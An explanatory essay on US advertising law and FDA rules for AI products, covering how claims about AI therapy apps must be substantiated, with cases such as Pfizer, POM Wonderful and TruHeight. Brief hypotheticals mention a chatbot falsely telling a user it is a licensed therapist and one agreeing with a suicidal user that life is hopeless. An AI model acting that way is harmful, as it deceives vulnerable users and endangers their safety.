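# What evidence must support claims about what AI products can do and achieve

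## What counts as a claim, and who has to prove it?

Companies that sell AI products for health care, legal help and other professional work advertise how accurate the products are, how they compare with human professionals and what they will do for users. In the United States, general advertising law covers these statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which it has read since 1972 as requiring a company to have evidence for a factual claim, known as substantiation, before publishing it. How much evidence a company needs depends on what it claimed, so a dispute over an advertisement starts with working out what the advertisement conveyed to people.

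### One advertisement, three kinds of proof

The maker of a hypothetical therapy app advertises that it is "trained on clinical guidelines", "detects depression with 95 percent accuracy", and "reduces depression".

The phrase about guidelines describes how the company built the app, and the company's own records could show which guidelines it used and how. But most buyers would take the phrase to mean that the app's advice follows the guidelines. Training records cannot show that, because a model trained on a document can still contradict it. To support that claim, the company would need clinicians to check a large sample of the app's answers against the guidelines.

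The statement that an app "detects depression with 95 percent accuracy" is a capability claim, which says that a product can perform a task to some standard. To support it, the company has to test the app on people whom clinicians have diagnosed separately and count how often the app agrees with the clinicians. If 5 of every 100 people tested have depression, an app that tells everyone they don't have it is 95 percent accurate but detects no one. So the company also needs to know how many depressed people the app caught and how many healthy people it flagged, in a group that resembles its customers. Makers of AI products often base capability claims on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. A benchmark for this app could be a set of written case descriptions, but a high score would show only that the app can sort written cases.

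"Reduces depression" is an outcome claim, which says that using a product changes something for the user. Flawless detection of depression would not support it. A survey in which users felt better after two months would not support it either, since depression often eases with time and people tend to look for help when they are at their worst. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* illustrates the same problem with an imaginary infant formula that supposedly relieves colic. The advertisement includes a chart from a pediatric journal in which colicky babies cry less and less over their first 12 weeks. This happens without the formula, but parents who see the chart will credit the formula. The standard solution is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a product or a comparison and compares the groups' results. Chance assignment makes the groups alike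 on average, including in how fast their members would have recovered on their own.

### What the audience takes away

As the guidelines example shows, an advertiser must be able to support both express claims, which the advertisement states outright, and implied claims, which reasonable people infer from it. Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. It presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety.

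To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the net impression, which is what reasonable consumers take from the advertisement as a whole. For example, the old Listerine label placed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC's commissioners, who decide its cases, held that the two lines together promised to cure a cold, although neither did so alone. Pictures can also imply claims. According to the staff guidance, a weight-loss brochure with doctors in white coats, microscopes and a pile of medical journals probably implies clinical proof. A therapy app with a clinical-sounding name and a photograph of a psychiatrist would risk implying the same.

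A disclaimer may not fix a misleading claim. The FTC guidance gives the example of a smartphone app whose flashing lights supposedly clear acne. A notice just below the claim, in the same print, says the app is for entertainment only and treats no medical condition. Staff consider the notice useless because it contradicts the claim. A disclosure also fails if a significant minority of consumers still take away the misleading message. Nor is it enough to call a study "promising" or "preliminary", because staff expect readers to take these words as praise for the study even when the advertiser meant them as a warning.

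A company is not responsible for every way people might misread its advertising. In a 1963 case, the Commission observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker does not deceive them by using the name. But the reasonable consumer belongs to the group the advertiser is addressing. The FTC judges an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and a cure marketed to dying patients by how an ordinary dying patient would respond. By that reasoning, the therapy app's promises would be judged by how an ordinary person who thinks they may be depressed would understand them.

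Praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, which lawyers call puffery, needs no proof. "The kindest app you'll ever meet" is probably puffery, but "as good as a therapist" is much harder to defend that way because a study could test it. Context can also defeat a puffery defense. A seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" lost that argument because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated factual claims and reinforced them. Calling a claim an opinion does not protect a speaker who does not hold that opinion or misstates the basis for it, and the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact.

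### Evidence first

The rule that evidence must come before the advertisement dates from an FTC case against the drug company Pfizer. In 1970 the FTC proposed a complaint over commercials claiming that Un-Burn, Pfizer's sunburn treatment, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". The complaint alleged that the commercials implied scientific testing that Pfizer had not done. It did not dispute that Un-Burn worked, as *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (Armstrong, 2021) points out.

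Pfizer's evidence was unimpressive. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, the company had not tested pain relief on humans before the campaign. It had injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, and doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for some fifty years. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because they decided that the law did not require well-controlled scientific tests for such a claim. But in the same opinion they announced a new duty for advertisers in general, which was to have a "reasonable basis" for any product claim. A company that makes a claim without one breaks the law, even if the claim is true.

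The commissioners argued partly that one manufacturer can test a product far more cheaply than thousands of buyers can, and that a buyer should not have to "enter into an economic gamble" to learn whether it works. They also considered competitors, who lose customers to a rival's unsupported promises. Hobbs (2004), in *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*, adds a legal reason for calling unsupported claims unfair, and not only deceptive. This let the Commission avoid a strained argument that every commercial implicitly promises laboratory tests, and set the level of proof by weighing costs and benefits. Hobbs had helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, and in a later recollection credited it with a lasting shift in the burden of proof.

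Twelve years later the FTC (1984) restated the rule in its policy statement on advertising substantiation, and there it used both theories. A factual claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it, so an advertiser without such grounds is being deceptive as well as unfair. If the advertisement names a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company must hold at least that much. Otherwise six factors decide what counts as a reasonable basis. Applied to the therapy app, they come out roughly like this:

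- The type of claim. "95 percent" is a measurement, so the company needs to have measured something.
- The product. Buyers can tell whether they like a snack. They cannot easily tell whether an app has diagnosed them correctly.
- The consequences if the claim is false. Someone whom the app wrongly clears may put off seeing a doctor.
- The benefits if it is true. An app that works could reach people who now get no help, and too strict a demand for proof would keep them from hearing about it.
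- The cost of getting the evidence. Comparing the app's verdicts with existing diagnoses should be much cheaper than following patients through a trial.
- The amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. For a treatment claim, that means asking clinical researchers, who will usually want a controlled trial.

The factors conflict, and there is no formula for combining them. For health claims, the FTC has already largely weighed them and settled on a stricter, scientific standard.

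A company must have its evidence before it makes a claim, which may surprise software companies used to shipping first and measuring later. If the app's maker publishes "reduces depression" in March with nothing to support it and completes a successful trial in September, it broke the law in March. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the earlier evidence were important, and how broad an order to impose. It often considers a complaint inappropriate once later evidence has proved the claim true, but this is at the agency's discretion, and a company cannot count on it.

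### Objections to the rule

The Duke note raised two objections that deserve an answer. The first was that advertisers cannot know whether their ads are legal, since a company could weigh the factors conscientiously and the FTC could weigh them again and reach the opposite result. The second was that Congress never meant an ad's legality to depend on anything except its truth. Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 law that gave the FTC its consumer protection powers, had told the Senate that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world.

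The second objection has weakened over time. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* (2023) lists thirteen litigated decisions from 1974 to 2015 that rest on the rule, and appeals courts upheld most of them at least in part. (Pfizer is not on the list, presumably because the Commission dismissed that complaint.) The rule is vague, but its defenders accept this because it keeps the rule flexible. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) argues that regulators can make two mistakes, letting false claims through and suppressing true ones, and that the evidence they require should reflect the harm each mistake would do. Pitofsky was not neutral, since he ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in the early 1970s and later chaired the agency. Still, the argument seems right for AI products, because one that could miss a suicide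 risk needs more testing than one that could recommend the wrong movie.

*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* also raises the concern that companies would respond by replacing factual claims with emotional appeals. This concern looks more serious now than it may have in 1973. For example, a therapy app advertised as "someone who is always there for you" offers no number to check. Judging ads by their net impression covers some of these cases, because an emotional appeal can still imply a health benefit, but proving that an ad implies a claim takes more work than identifying one it states outright.

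### Whose words they are, and who can act

The simplest case is a claim the company makes itself. The FTC counts press interviews, conference talks, social media posts and packaging as advertising, along with ordinary commercials. It has pursued advertising agencies, retailers and expert endorsers as well as manufacturers.

A company is responsible for third parties' statements when it uses them. In 1972 the FTC proposed a complaint against General Motors for an advertisement quoting an independent car magazine's verdict that the Chevrolet Vega was the best-handling passenger car ever built in the United States. The same principle applies to users' endorsements. In letters to about 670 marketers, the FTC (2023) warned against using endorsements to make deceptive performance claims or presenting an endorser's experience as typical when it is not.

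Statements can also come from the product itself. If a chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, no employee wrote that sentence or could have checked it beforehand, so a rule that requires evidence in advance does not fit it well.

Several bodies can act on a bad claim, and what they must prove differs. The FTC can win by showing that the company lacked a reasonable basis. Its 2023 letters went to sellers of supplements, over-the-counter drugs and similar goods, but the enclosed notice covers any marketer's claims about how a product performs. A company that has received the notice and knowingly does what it forbids risks a civil penalty, set in 2023 at up to $50,120 per violation. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a law firm's overview, counts thirteen FTC actions over deceptive claims about AI. For health products, the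 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has primary responsibility for labeling and the FTC for advertising. The FDA also regulates software whose intended use makes it a medical device. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and have mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover money in court. State licensing boards decide who may practice as a psychologist, a doctor or a lawyer.

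Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, but they then have the burden of proof. A competitor has to show that the statement was false or misleading, that it deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of the audience, that it was material, and that the competitor suffered or will probably suffer harm. Showing that the company had no evidence for the statement is generally not enough. If the statement is literally false, such as "AI-powered" for a product with no AI in it, the court presumes that it deceived people; otherwise the competitor usually needs a consumer survey to prove deception. Buyers can sue too. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone customers who said that it had advertised AI features before they were available.

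Companies also challenge one another's advertisements outside the courts by complaining to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that applies the Pfizer factors. Its approval does not protect a company from the FTC, which judges each case for itself.

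## What evidence must stand behind an advertised health benefit?

To have a reasonable basis for a health claim, an advertiser must have "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC staff describe the evidence they accept in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022, which replaced a 1998 guide for sellers of dietary supplements. The new guidance covers all health-related products, including apps. Most of its examples still involve supplements, but the reasoning also applies to software.

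By the agency's definition, a study counts if experts in the relevant condition conducted and evaluated it objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The quality and amount of evidence must also be sufficient to show that the claim is true, given everything else known on the subject. The definition doesn't specify a kind of study, but staff add that, "as a general matter", a health benefit claim needs randomized, controlled testing on humans.

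Staff allow an exception where a trial is not feasible and experts in the field accept observational studies, which record what people already do and how they fare. The guidance gives the example of a supplement for keeping good eyesight into old age. A trial would take at least ten years, but two large studies link long-term use of the ingredient to better vision after 70, and the link has a plausible biological explanation. If experts accept that kind of evidence and nothing contradicts it, the company may make the claim, as long as it doesn't suggest quick results. The maker of a therapy app would struggle to use this exception, because depression can change measurably within weeks and a company can easily give an app to a randomly chosen half of its volunteers. Observational data on apps are also hard to interpret, since people may keep using an app because they are getting better.

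Customer surveys are never enough to support an advertised health benefit. In one of the staff's examples, an advertiser accurately reports that more than 75 percent of its customers noticed better memory after taking a supplement. The customers may have improved because they expected to, or for reasons unrelated to the product. Expert advice isn't enough either. In another example, the seller of an online brain-training program correctly quotes a respected medical institution that recommends regular mental stimulation to improve memory and help stave off dementia. That advice is a judgment based on the best evidence available at the time, and the institution never tested the program. A clinical guideline that recommends cognitive behavioral therapy for depression would likewise not show that a chatbot can deliver it.

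### Making the comparison fair

Even a trial can mislead, so staff also look at how the researchers ran it. They start with the control group, the participants who do not get the product. Without one, researchers cannot separate the product's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect, or practice (people usually do better on a memory test the second time they take it).

In the appeals court opinion *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) described a study sponsored by the pomegranate-juice company POM Wonderful. Forty-six men who had already been treated for prostate cancer drank the juice daily. Their "PSA doubling time", which lengthens as tumor growth slows, rose from 15 months to 54. But it commonly lengthens after surgery or radiation anyway, and without a control group nobody could tell whether the juice had lengthened it further.

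Researchers also have to compare their results with the control group's. In another staff example, 200 people with osteoarthritis take part in a well-designed 90-day trial of a protein shake. The study's author reports that those who drank the shake improved significantly between the first day and the last. The placebo group also improved significantly, and the difference between the groups was not significant. If depression scores fall by six points among an app's users and by five in the control group, the app accounts for at most one point of the drop.

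Staff want people to be randomly assigned to the groups because the most motivated volunteers might pick the app if they could choose. Staff will also accept carefully matched groups, although researchers can match people only on traits they have measured. Random assignment can still leave the groups unequal when a trial is small. In a POM-sponsored trial of 45 heart patients, the placebo group began with significantly worse blood flow than the juice group.

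Blinding means that participants and researchers don't know who is getting the real treatment. Without it, participants may feel better, or say they do, because they know they got the real treatment, and researchers may score those participants generously. Staff expect both groups to be blinded. Where that isn't feasible, they want a study "blinded to the fullest extent possible".

A trial can also mislead if it leaves out the people who quit. Suppose 100 people get an app, 60 stop using it because it isn't helping, and the other 40 feel better. Averaging only those 40 results would make a useless app look good. Staff therefore recommend an intent-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they dropped out or barely used the product. This works well only if the researchers keep measuring the people who left. Otherwise they have to estimate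 the missing results, and the more people have left, the more the finding depends on those estimates.

### Luck and selective reporting

A difference between two groups is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the product does nothing. Requiring significance reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, but that risk grows with each additional test researchers run.

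The staff's example is a brain-stimulation device for home use. Its maker runs a randomized, double-blind trial on people with depression and tracks their symptoms with eight validated measures. The treated group does significantly better on one measure, and the other seven show no difference. The maker does not statistically correct for having run eight tests. Staff say the maker cannot claim any benefit for depression on this basis.

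The arithmetic supports them. If the device does nothing, each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 0.66. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34.

If a trial tested a useless device on eight independent measures of depression, each at the 5 percent threshold, it would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The real figure would probably be lower, because measures of depression in the same people tend to move together. In the usual two-sided test, half of the false positives would also make the device look harmful. The chance of at least one false positive that favors the device is 1 − 0.975^8, or about 18 percent, which is still far too high. The simplest correction divides the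 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the eight measures would then have to reach 0.625 percent, which lowers the overall risk of a false positive to just under 5 percent. This correction makes a real but modest effect harder to detect, so a company does better to choose one main measure before the trial begins.

Staff want companies to fix that choice in a written protocol, along with the research question and methods, and to register the trial in a public database. An outsider can then see that there were eight measures even if the advertisement mentions one. An outsider can also see whether researchers looked for a favorable subgroup afterwards. When the maker of the protein shake searched its data again, it found a significant benefit among people with the mildest arthritis. Staff treat such a finding as a reason to run another trial in that group, since anyone who checks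 enough subgroups will find an apparent benefit in one.

POM's trial on erectile dysfunction shows how much a result can depend on the choice of measure. Fifty-three men drank juice for four weeks and a placebo for another four. On a single unvalidated question, 47 percent reported improvement with the juice and 32 percent with the placebo, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). On a validated 15-item questionnaire, the difference was far from significant (p = 0.72). POM's press release named both measures but gave results only for the first.

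Statistical significance also does not show that a benefit is large. A trial with tens of thousands of users could detect a difference of a fifth of a point on a 27-point depression scale, which no patient would notice. Staff require a benefit large enough to matter to consumers' health.

### All the evidence, and the right claim

A company may not rely on one favorable study and ignore later ones that fail to confirm it. POM's best-known figure came from a small study of people with narrowed neck arteries. The thickness of their artery walls, a sign of plaque, fell by up to 30 percent in ten patients who drank the juice for a year and rose by 9 percent in nine who did not. Two larger trials later randomly assigned 73 and 289 participants to drink the juice or a placebo, and neither found a significant difference in artery thickness. POM had both results by 2006 but delayed publication of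 the second until 2009. In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on advertisements featuring the 30 percent figure.

Staff expect advertisers to consider all the relevant research and give more weight to the more reliable studies. If the stronger evidence points against a benefit, even a carefully qualified claim is likely to be deceptive.

Even a sound study must test the benefit being advertised. In a staff example, an advertisement shows a man who has mislaid his keys and calls a brain-training program "clinically proven to improve memory". The company's controlled trial had significant results, but it tested working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information such as numbers for a short time. Losing one's keys is a different kind of memory failure. The FTC settled a case over brain-training claims with the maker of Lumosity in 2016. The people in the trial must also match the advertisement's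 audience. A tea that makes people with poor circulation to the brain more alert may do nothing for healthy adults. By the same reasoning, a four-week trial on mildly stressed students would not support a promise of lasting relief from depression.

### The pomegranate case

By 2010, POM and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies at 44 institutions. The FTC's commissioners still ruled in 2013 that the company's advertisements made misleading claims about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM appealed their order, which barred it from claiming that any food, drug or supplement treats or prevents a disease unless it had at least two randomized trials with significant results.

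The appeals court upheld the ruling on the past advertisements. Medical researchers had testified that experts in cardiology and urology require randomized trials before they accept that a product treats or prevents disease. POM pointed out that one of these experts had given advice on diet and exercise without trial evidence. The expert answered that giving advice based on the best available evidence differs from stating that a cause has been established, and the court accepted this answer. POM's own experts disagreed about the need for trials, but the court did not have to resolve the disagreement because it reviewed only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding. The decision therefore does not set a rule that every health claim needs a trial.

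POM also argued that trials of food are impractical because it is hard to "blind" a fruit, but several of its own studies had used a convincing placebo drink. It added that doctors cannot ethically deprive a control group of vitamin C for a decade, but Srinivasan observed that nobody had explained why it would be unethical to go without pomegranate juice. The court took the cost of trials more seriously, but said that a company that can't afford one can make a weaker claim and tell consumers clearly about the limits of its research.

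The court rejected the two-trial requirement on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the FTC could punish the old advertisements. An order that restricts future advertising must pass a separate test: it must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The court decided that requiring one trial for disease claims met this test, but requiring two for every such claim did not.

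There is a good statistical argument for a second trial. If a product does nothing, one trial has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive at the 5 percent level, and two independent trials have a 1 in 400 chance of both producing one. The judges agreed that two trials give more certainty than one, but said that three would give even more. They imagined a large, flawless trial that every expert considered conclusive. Under the FTC's order, a company could tell customers about that trial only with a disclaimer calling the evidence inconclusive, and the disclaimer itself would be misleading. The FTC's own experts had testified that the heart claims needed two trials, but that one could be enough for the other two conditions.

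Under the court's decision, the FTC can still require two trials if it can give specific reasons, as it once did for claims that one painkiller works better than another. Consistent with that decision, FTC staff say in the 2022 guidance that they don't require a set number of trials, give extra weight to independent replication, and value quality over quantity.

### Does the law go as far as the guidance?

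Lawyers for the supplement industry objected to the guidance. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022), published the day after it appeared, accused the FTC of redefining the law without asking for public comment. In the 1998 guide, staff had called controlled human trials the most reliable evidence, but they set no formula and also considered animal, laboratory and population studies. The law firm reads the new version as making trials "the only form of evidence that will suffice". The firm is right that the starting point has moved, but it exaggerates, given the words "as a general matter" and the eyesight example. *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), from the law firm Cooley, plays down the change, calling the basic legal framework materially the same as in 1998.

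Kelley Drye disclosed that it represented a company with a stake in the matter, Quincy Bioscience, which sells the memory supplement Prevagen. According to the Second Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court in New York, the FTC and New York State alleged that Quincy's own placebo-controlled trial contradicted its advertising because it found no significant improvement in memory. The same court heard a further appeal in the case in February 2026, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026).

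The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement makers' trade association, made the fullest case against the trial requirement. Its *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) asked the FTC to confirm that no fixed rule requires randomized trials for supplements and food. It argued that such a rule would be stricter than the standard for approving new drugs, which leaves regulators some flexibility. It also cited the history of vitamin B12 research, in which a 1926 study with no control group found that a diet rich in liver reversed pernicious anemia in 45 patients. Chemists isolated the vitamin in 1948, and laboratory work then explained its role in nerves and energy metabolism. The association's press release, *CRN to FTC* (2023), added that withholding a necessary nutrient from a control group could be unethical. The only public response, reported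 in Natural Products Insider's *CRN petition to FTC*, was a spokesman's statement that the agency does not comment on outside petitions.

In the vitamin example, pernicious anemia was usually fatal, so when dozens of patients recovered, the diet was the obvious explanation. Depression often improves without treatment, so a similar study of 45 app users would prove very little. Going without the app also wouldn't cause a deficiency, as going without a vitamin can.

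The legal objections are harder to dismiss. According to Keller and Heckman's *FTC’s Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, the guidance imposes a general requirement instead of applying the Pfizer factors. Staff do list the factors, and one of them is what experts consider reasonable, so the default requirement is best understood as a prediction of what experts will say about most health claims. If the prediction is wrong for a particular product, the FTC would have to persuade a judge with evidence from the relevant field.

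JD Supra's *The FTC’s New Guidance on Health*, a commentary by practicing lawyers, argues that case law never supported requiring randomized trials by default. Critics rely most on a 2015 case about Bayer's probiotics. Bayer was under an order that required "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and a federal judge ruled that those words did not require randomized trials. FTC staff reply in an endnote that the case settled only whether Bayer had violated that order, and that a Florida court rejected the same argument from a weight-loss company in 2018. The law firm Kelley Drye answers that the order defined the evidence in the same terms the FTC uses for everyone. In 2008, an appeals court ruled against the seller of a pain-relief bracelet but remarked that the law does not require placebo-controlled, double-blind testing for consumer products in general.

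The precedents that staff cite are strongest for claims about disease, weight loss and similar measurable effects. In the POM case, the commissioners declined to decide what evidence general health claims need, and their order did not require trials for those claims. The dispute makes little difference for an app that "reduces depression", because depression is a disease and researchers in the field routinely run trials. It is less clear what evidence an app that "helps you feel calmer" needs, unless the rest of the advertisement makes people think the app treats an anxiety disorder.

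### Where the guidance stands in 2026

The FTC's current leaders have taken the same position as the guidance, which dates from the previous administration. In April 2026 the agency accused TruHeight, which sells supplements marketed as making children and teenagers taller, of making unsupported claims. The "clinical evidence" TruHeight advertised was one company-sponsored study that measured 32 participants over six months, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*. Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that every advertising claim needs a reasonable basis and that "Health claims are no different", according to NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026). In their statement on the case, Ferguson and fellow commissioner Meador cited the POM decision as authority for requiring randomized trials. The order, which the FTC made final in July, requires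 the company and its two principals to pay $750,000. For certain claims, it calls for randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials "where appropriate".

A direct legal challenge to the requirement failed the same month. The FTC had brought a case against Xlear, a nasal spray maker, over claims that its spray prevents and treats COVID-19. The agency dropped the case in March 2025, and Xlear then sued the agency. Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements* (2025) summarizes the complaint, in which Xlear argued that the FTC Act has never made a claim unlawful merely because the agency considers it unsubstantiated. Xlear relied on *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges should interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

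A federal judge in Utah dismissed the suit on July 27, 2026, without deciding who was right. The FTC had taken no position on advertisements Xlear had not yet run, so there was nothing concrete to review. Xlear said it was challenging the requirement as a whole. The legal blog post *challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe* (2026) explains that Xlear would then have had to show that the Act never requires a company to substantiate a health claim.

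The guidance survived partly because it lacks the force of law, as FTC staff state in it. The judge reasoned that a document that orders nobody to do anything cannot injure Xlear. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, describe the framework as intact but the *Loper Bright* question as open. They expect the argument to return as a defense when the FTC sues a company. As of early December 2026, the FTC had not announced that it would withdraw or replace the guidance.

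### A fair test of a chatbot

The guidance has no special rules for conversational software, so a company that wants to test a therapy chatbot has to work from the general principles. The first difficulty is blinding. A placebo can look exactly like the pill being tested, but people know whether they have been talking to a chatbot. If the control group is put on a waiting list, its members know they are getting nothing, and disappointment may worsen their results while hope improves those of the chatbot's users. Depression questionnaires add to the problem because patients rate their own symptoms knowing which group they are in. An interviewer who doesn't know who used the chatbot would help, but would still depend on what patients report.

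A better comparison is a second chatbot with the same name, design and friendly tone that talks about everyday matters instead of giving therapy. Participants would know they were using a chatbot, but not which one. At the end, the researchers could ask them to guess, and if most guessed correctly, the blinding failed. A software company can build such a program more easily than POM could imitate pomegranate juice, so a court might not readily accept that blinding was impossible.

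It is less obvious what the placebo should contain. Perhaps a lonely person feels better because something answers kindly at two in the morning, and the therapy techniques add nothing. A trial against a friendly chatbot without those techniques would then find no difference, even though both programs help. A trial against a waiting list would find a difference, but could not show whether it came from the chatbot's company or from the hope of getting better. A company could reasonably run both comparisons in one trial with three groups, and should then advertise only what it found. A benefit over waiting does not show that the therapy techniques work, and neither result supports "as good as a therapist", which needs a comparison with therapists. The company could also compare its product with a free general-purpose chatbot. This may be the most useful comparison for buyers, because the FTC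 counts paying extra for something that works no better than a cheaper alternative as an economic injury.

A study of one version of a product may not support claims about an updated version. Staff ask whether the product on sale has the same formulation as the one studied. In one of their examples, a company cites trials of a botanical extract but makes its own extract by a different method, which gives it a significantly different chemical profile. Staff say the company shouldn't rely on those trials alone. A chatbot can change as much overnight if its maker replaces the underlying language model or rewrites its instructions. By the time a year-long trial publishes its results, the version it tested may no longer be available.

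A workable compromise would be to keep one version of the product fixed during the trial and decide in advance which later changes count as minor. Requiring a new trial for every update would be excessive and would discourage companies from fixing dangerous answers quickly, but ignoring updates would let a company advertise indefinitely using results from a discarded version. A new color scheme would count as minor, while a new model would at least call for blinded clinicians to compare the old and new versions' answers, and probably for a shorter randomized comparison. If the new version behaves very differently, the old trial no longer supports the claim.

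Supplement makers have a related dispute with the FTC over whether they must test a whole product or only its ingredients, and the Council for Responsible Nutrition says that courts have often accepted tests of ingredients. For a chatbot, the closest thing to an ingredient is a therapy technique that human therapists have tested. Those tests are weaker evidence for the chatbot than a trial of a vitamin is for another pill containing it, because the chatbot generates new responses in every conversation and can get the technique wrong.

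## When must a mental-health app prove that it works before it is sold?

The FTC requires a company to have evidence for a health claim before publishing it, but does not ask to see the evidence in advance. A company can start selling a therapy app and hear from the agency years later, or never. The FDA reviews many medical devices before anyone may sell them. Whether the maker of a mental-health app must convince a regulator first therefore depends on whether the app is a medical device, which depends mostly on what the maker intends it to be used for.

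### How a purpose makes software a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app marketed as a treatment for depression would therefore normally need FDA review, while one marketed as supporting wellbeing might not, even if both offered the same exercises and ran on the same language model.

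Whether an app counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, which the maker cannot settle just by choosing milder wording. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what those people say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. Suppose an app's store page promises only "support for life's ups and downs", but the app opens with a standard depression questionnaire and the company advertises to people who search for "depression treatment". The FDA would have good grounds for calling it a device.

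The FDA also does not currently enforce its device rules against some software that meets the definition of a device but that it considers low-risk, a policy called enforcement discretion. One of its examples is an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Another is an app that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. An app can therefore mention a diagnosis without triggering a review, as long as its failure would do little harm.

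The FDA also chooses not to regulate general wellness products, and it reissued its guidance on them in January 2026. A product qualifies only if its maker intends it solely for wellness and it poses little risk to users' safety. Stress management and better sleep count as wellness uses, but treating an anxiety disorder does not. A maker may sometimes mention a disease if its link to a healthy habit is well established, for instance by saying that the habit can help people live well with the disease. The 2026 changes mostly concerned wearable sensors and did little to clarify how the guidance applies to chatbots.

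The guidance's test for low risk suits chatbots badly because it concentrates on physical hazards such as implants, lasers and radiation. A chatbot has none of these, but it can agree with a suicidal user that life is hopeless. Two speakers disagreed about this at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that such products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, called the boundary between wellness tools and mental-health devices flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is stronger, since users can type about suicide whatever label the maker chooses.

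Most mental-health apps count as wellness products rather than medical devices. The FDA cites estimates of tens of thousands of apps for monitoring and supporting mental health, but by November 2025 it had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by the app maker Veisund, reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, and that none was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. Advertising an app as an "FDA-approved AI therapist" would therefore be false.

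### What has been enough

The FDA offers device makers three main routes to market. For a high-risk device, the maker needs premarket approval and must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. For a low- or moderate-risk device that resembles one already on sale, the maker can file a 510(k) notification showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor.

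A treatment app that takes the 510(k) route generally still needs a clinical trial of its own. An FDA official told the November meeting that the existing rules for non-AI treatment apps require well-controlled clinical trials, software validation, a hazard analysis and suitable labeling. The agency expects the control group to get a sham app that matches the real one in everything but the therapy, including how long people spend using it. It says this is because people in behavioral health studies often improve a great deal on a placebo.

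Motivista, a prescription smartphone app from Click Therapeutics, met this standard in 2026. It treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure. In a 16-week phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assigned patients taking antipsychotics to Motivista or a control app. The Motivista group improved more on an interview-based measure of motivation and pleasure. The FDA granted 510(k) clearance on July 30, according to Moen. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that the clearance covers adults who use the app alongside outpatient care managed by a clinician. Motivista is not a conversational AI, so the program the researchers tested can stay much the same after it goes on sale.

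The clearance supports only the claim that Motivista treats negative symptoms of schizophrenia in adults who are also under a clinician's care. It does not support claims that the app treats schizophrenia as a whole, which also involves hallucinations and delusions, or that patients can use it instead of seeing a clinician.

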